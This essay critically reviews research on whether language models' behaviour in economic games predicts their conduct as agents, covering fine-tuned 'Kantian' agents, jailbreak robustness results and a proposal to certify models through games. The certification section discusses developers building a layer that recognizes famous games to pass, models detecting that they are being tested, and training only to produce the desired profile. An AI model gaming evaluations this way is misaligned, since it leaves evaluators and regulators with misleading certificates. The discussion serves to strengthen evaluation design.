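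An evaluator is much less likely to want a model to give more of a currency when it is called "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", or to take more from a shared resource when a sentence uses "pre-filled" instead of "pre-selected". These changes in behavior are better evidence that a model is responding to something irrelevant.

For the richer stories, a researcher could use Krupka and Weber's method to measure the norm under each wording. Suppose raters consider $5 of $10 the right gift from leftover project money but only $4 from a bonus. A model that always gives $2 less than the norm would give $3 in the first case and $2 in the second. A regression fitted to gifts under one wording would mispredict gifts under the other, even though the model followed the same rule in both.

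## Whether game behaviour predicts what a model does in other tasks

A model's score may stay the same when a game is reworded and still predict nothing about its behaviour outside the games. Many people want such scores for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out jobs, such as spending a customer's money. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how models behave, warns that good results on tests made for people do not establish that a model has the underlying capacity. It also describes a gap between what models predict and how they act. For example, models can predict that taking turns would solve a coordination game and still fail to take turns when they play it.

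### What a proper test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether contributions in a public-goods game predict how a model treats other people's money. It has 40 models play the game. Each model then books travel for the sales department with a card that can also charge the research department's budget, which the model may not spend. The company records whether the model stays within the sales budget and reports its spending truthfully.

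The company has to choose the games, the wording and the scoring before it sees any bookings. Six game scores and three measures of conduct give 18 possible correlations, and about one of them would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

The booking task should look nothing like an experiment, and the model's choices should have consequences within it. For example, if the model takes the research department's money, that department's next booking should fail. Asking the model what it would do with the card would only produce another answer about an imaginary situation.

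The fewer models a study compares, the stronger a correlation must be to count as statistically significant. With ten models, it has to be at least 0.63, and with 40, about 0.31. If models from one developer behave alike, 40 models from five developers provide less evidence than 40 independent models would, so the 0.31 threshold is too low.

The company should also check whether simpler information would predict conduct just as well. Suppose game scores correlate at 0.5 with staying within budget, but general capability, as measured by ordinary benchmarks, correlates at 0.7 with both. Among equally capable models, the correlation between the game and the conduct is then

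(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.02.

A game could appear to predict a model's behaviour in other tasks well, yet add almost nothing to what benchmark scores already predict. Differences between developers could likewise explain a correlation.

### Team games and science reports

Few studies relate game scores to agents' conduct, and those that measure honesty, care with other people's resources or staying within authorized limits are especially rare. Yan and colleagues report a correlation between human-like expectations of trust and a safety-risk score, but those expectations are about what other people will do.

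The closest thing to a proper test is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which comes from a different research team than *Social Priors*. Kumar and colleagues had 41 downloadable models play six group games. Copies of each model then worked in four teams that analyzed a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The teams drew on one shared computing budget, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports.

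The table shows how much a report's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each game score. These estimates control for the models' size, whether they were reasoning models, and their results on three capability benchmarks.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the group's lowest effort counts | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
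| Contribution toward a shared threshold | +0.002 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Units withdrawn for productive work | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Amount taken from a common pool | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Amount taken when others can punish | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Public-goods contribution | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

The table doesn't show a general benefit from cooperation, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well its teams work. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the first game wrote reports that were more accurate, but less complete and lower in quality.

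The average number of units a model withdrew from a shared pool was the only behaviour that predicted all three grades in the same direction. This result is hard to interpret because a higher average could mean more effort or more waste. In the game, each player can withdraw up to 10 units to do productive work and gives up a point for each one. If everyone withdraws 6, both groups produce enough and each player earns 14 points. If everyone withdraws 5, production falls short and everyone loses points, while withdrawing more than 6 is wasteful. The article concludes that models that "withdraw from joint processes" write worse reports, but withdrawing units is how a player takes part in this game.

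The two common-pool scores measure nearly the same behavior but have large, opposite effects on quality. Kumar and colleagues think this reflects how models respond to the threat of punishment. However, regressions often give large, opposite effects to two strongly correlated predictors. A model one standard deviation higher on both scores would gain only 0.13 in quality.

The estimates are also less certain than they would be if the 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions were independent. A model's game score is the same in all its combinations, so there are only 41 game profiles, from 12 families of models. The equation for the grades has no term for the family or the individual model, and it lets the grades influence the estimated game scores. When Kumar and colleagues fixed the game scores before fitting the equation, most effects remained, but the share of variation in quality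 that the equation explained fell from 53 to 41 percent.

Some game scores may reflect a weak grasp of the rules. Several small models took nearly the maximum from the common pool, which looks selfish, but they also contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round toward a threshold they could have reached with one token each, which looks generous. These models seem to choose extreme numbers in every game. Poor reports in the science task also probably reflect a lack of skill more often than a lack of concern for others, because the agents all had the same goal and a selfish agent had no obvious reason to hold back.

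### Estimating a model's preferences and changing them

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) estimated one model's preferences from its play, trained the model to have other preferences, and tested the results outside the games.

In one study, GPT-4o played three one-shot games with two options per move: a trust game, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The model cooperated as first mover in 97 percent of the dilemmas, compared with 30 percent for 112 people in an earlier experiment. It returned money in 95 percent of the trust games, compared with 33 percent for the people. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, but GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs.

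The researchers summarized these choices with a formula that extends Fehr and Schmidt's. A player's satisfaction is

(1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

The number κ (kappa) is the weight on Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

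Suppose two players each get 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. A player who learns that her partner has cooperated can defect and finish 80 points ahead. If β is 0.61, the estimate for GPT-4o, and we leave κ aside, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41 to her. That is less than the 65 she gets by cooperating, so she cooperates. With the human estimate of 0.24, defecting is worth 71, so she defects.

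To see what κ does, suppose that both players move at the same time and she thinks the other player will cooperate with a probability of 0.3. If she is purely selfish, cooperating is worth 26.5 to her and defecting is worth 44.5. If κ is 0.5 and the other two numbers are zero, cooperating is worth (26.5 + 65)/2, or about 46, and defecting is worth (44.5 + 25)/2, or about 35.

To train two new agents, Lu and colleagues generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas for each agent. Each game came with a written calculation and the best answer according to the formula. All three numbers were zero for the self-interested agent, and the Kantian agent differed only in having a κ of 0.5. The table shows the estimates before and after training.

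| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, give different figures for GPT-4o in a policy proposal, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. They put β at 0.67, α at 0.18 and κ at about zero, presumably based on an earlier version of the study. Both sets imply an unusually strong dislike of being ahead, but only one implies that GPT-4o minds being behind as much as people do. Lu and colleagues describe the estimates as a compact summary of the model's choices, not as its true preferences.

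Training brought the Kantian agent's κ close to its target, but the self-interested agent's κ rose when it should have been zero. The self-interested agent also always cooperated as first mover, although by its own stated expectations, in the game with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, it would earn about 36 points on average by cooperating and about 56 by defecting. It returned money in 55 percent of trust games, but in only 9 percent in a version without identity cues. Lu and colleagues consider the effect of such cues small, but a score that changes this much is a poor basis for predicting behaviour in other tasks.

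### From the games to safety, moral dilemmas and prices

The most striking improvement outside the games was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On a benchmark of such prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.22 out of 1 for robustness and the fine-tuned model scored 0.84, close to the 0.88 of OpenAI's o1. Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97 on questions that test for social stereotypes and whose answers are in the text. The fine-tuned model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and its factual accuracy and rate of invented answers barely changed.

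Lu and colleagues then asked the agents about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger group of pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained agents always judged it moral to save the pedestrians, while about a quarter of people disagreed. The agents also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested agent gave an average of 20 when the passengers included a family member and 87.5 when they included a coworker. The Kantian agent gave about 66 in both cases.

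The self-interested agent's answers changed with the passenger, as one might expect from someone with a personal stake. But its average answer on buying a car that protects its passengers was 0 when it was riding with family and about 1 with a coworker, even though someone who cares about her own survival would presumably want that car.

The tables in the February 2026 version of the study don't generally support Chen and colleagues' claim that the Kantian agent's answers come closest to people's moral judgments. For example, when people imagined themselves as the passenger, they rated saving the most lives at 76 out of 100. GPT-4o averaged 95, and both trained agents gave 100.

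The last application was a simulated market in which two copies of an agent repeatedly set prices. Under ordinary competition, each would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt told the agents to protect long-run profits, and another encouraged them to explore and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives the average prices at the end of three runs.

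| Agents | Protect long-run profits | Explore and undercut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian agents charged the least, which is good for customers but does not follow from their formula. A Kantian seller with a κ of 0.5 gives half the weight to the profit she would make if her rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the demand formula that Lu and colleagues used, two such sellers would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, while two purely selfish sellers would each charge about 1.47. Prices in repeated play are harder to predict exactly, because selfish sellers may also keep prices high, but neither formula gives a seller a reason to charge less than 1.47.

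Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with favoring outcomes that everyone could adopt. This would make sense if the agents also cared about their customers, but the formula includes only the two sellers' payoffs. Training clearly changed the prices, but not in the way the formula predicts.

### Does the score predict, or does training spread?

In these experiments, training a model on the prisoner's dilemma changed both its play and its behavior in other tasks. This is better evidence that the effects of training carry over to other tasks than that game scores predict behavior in them, because it doesn't show that models that cooperate more in the game generally behave better in those tasks.

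A comparison of two untrained models suggests caution about using games to predict safety. GPT-4o contributed to the public good much more often than o1 in Li and Shirado's experiment, but o1 was far more robust against jailbreaks. Choosing the safer model by its public-goods contributions would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one, although two models are too few to establish a relation.

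Lu and colleagues report benchmark results for only one fine-tuned model, which Chen and colleagues identify as the Kantian one. If the self-interested agent also scored about 0.84 on the jailbreak benchmark, moral concern couldn't explain the improvement. Other features of the training examples might explain it, such as strict instructions and careful calculations before each answer.

Training another copy of GPT-4o as a neutral control would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give it 400 problems that have the same layout and equally long calculations but affect nobody else, such as choices between lotteries. If this copy became just as robust, the likely cause would be the style of the examples or the additional training. If only the Kantian copy improved, the moral content would be a much better explanation. Training further copies with κ at 0.25 and 0.75 would show whether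 conduct changes as κ increases.

Even a clear result from these controls would show only that training can change a model's behaviour in games and in other tasks together. To test whether one predicts the other, researchers would have to estimate the preferences of many existing models and record what they expect each to do in a new task before running it. The proposal also cites work in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated areas. This is further evidence that the effects of training spread, but it involves no game scores.

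### Certifying models through games

Chen and colleagues propose using this method in regulation. An accredited evaluator would estimate a model's preferences by having it play games relevant to its intended job, and would also test it in simulated institutions. For example, a model that handles other people's money would play trust games, and one that sets prices would face a simulated rival. Developers could retrain a model with an unsuitable profile and submit it again. They would give the evaluator access to the model but would not have to publish its code or training data.

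The lighter version of the proposal would require a developer to pass the tests, document them and disclose information about how it rewards the model during training. If the model later caused harm, a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise. The stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

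Each certificate would cover one version of a model with a particular system prompt, set of tools, area of work and authority to make decisions. A change to any of these could require a new test. This restriction is sensible because wording could change behavior a lot in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behavior beyond the games used to estimate it.

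A developer might add a layer to its model that recognizes famous games and plays them fairly. Under one proposal, evaluators would therefore vary the payoffs, stories and institutional settings so widely that nobody could prepare for every version. They would also look for fair play that stays the same when the payoffs change. Regulators would treat deliberate test detection like the illegal software that makes a car pollute less during an emissions test.

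Checking whether a model plays the same way when the payoffs change would catch only a crude cheat. A more sophisticated cheat could recognize the game, calculate a fair answer for the new payoffs, and pass. The check would also flag honest models that always share equally. Chen and colleagues treat insensitivity to payoffs as a warning sign, but they found it in ordinary GPT-4o, which nobody had designed to cheat.

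Varying the payoffs and stories is a stronger safeguard against memorized answers, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested. An evaluator would learn more by also giving the model ordinary work, like the travel bookings.

Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's estimated preferences with only 400 examples, so a developer that knows the desired profile could train its model to produce it and may not need to hide anything. This would be an improvement if the training also made the model more careful with customers' money. But if it changed only how the model plays the games, the certificate would become less informative as more developers trained for it. Scores would therefore have to predict conduct among models trained to pass, not just among models without that training, where researchers first found the relation.

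### When a simulated market misleads

The proposal uses simulated institutions to check whether a profile predicts conduct, so a flawed simulation could make a useless score look valid. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, examined this risk in their own simulation of hotel bookings, with models as buyers and sellers. They tested two rules, which barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget or other private circumstances and from forcing optional extras into the basic package.

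At first the rules seemed to increase buyers' and sellers' total gain for all three model sizes tested. But sellers under the rules used a form that listed extras separately, so buyers could choose the best combination, while the other sellers could offer only a single package. Zhu and Chang then gave both groups of sellers the same form.

| Size of model | Effect of the rules at first | Effect with the same form |
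|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the apparent benefit for the smallest model came from the form. Chance was also a problem. Zhu and Chang chose the four buyers with the largest gains in the 14-billion-parameter model and reran each case three times. The average gain fell from 229 to 38, with a margin of error that included zero.

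The sellers may not have been pursuing profit in the way their prompts implied. When Zhu and Chang told them more forcefully to make money, their average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. This shows that describing a model as a profit-seeking seller isn't enough to make it act like one, but the comparison involved only three buyers, so it doesn't show that more forceful instructions generally reduce profit.

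Zhu and Chang therefore propose four checks before anyone draws conclusions about policy from a simulation. The agents must respond to the incentives they are meant to have. The groups compared must differ only in the rule being tested. The result must be large compared with the variation between repeated runs. The evaluator must also report the effects on buyers, sellers and their combined gain, because a lower price may only move money from sellers to buyers.

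In tests with simple programmed sellers, the rules raised buyers' gains by 44.0 whether the seller maximized profit or forced wasteful extras on buyers. But the combined gain fell by 24.5 with the profit-maximizing seller and rose by 18.7 with the wasteful one. An evaluator who looked only at buyers would have approved of the rules equally in both cases.

The experiment used small models and one kind of transaction, and it did not test the certification proposal. But its third check applies to the pricing results that Chen and colleagues cite. Lu and colleagues averaged 60 rounds from only three runs for each combination of agents and prompt. Since an agent's price depends on its earlier prices, the 60 rounds are much weaker evidence than 60 separate markets would be. With so few runs, the Kantian agents' price of 1.44 may not be reliably different from the competitive price of 1.47.
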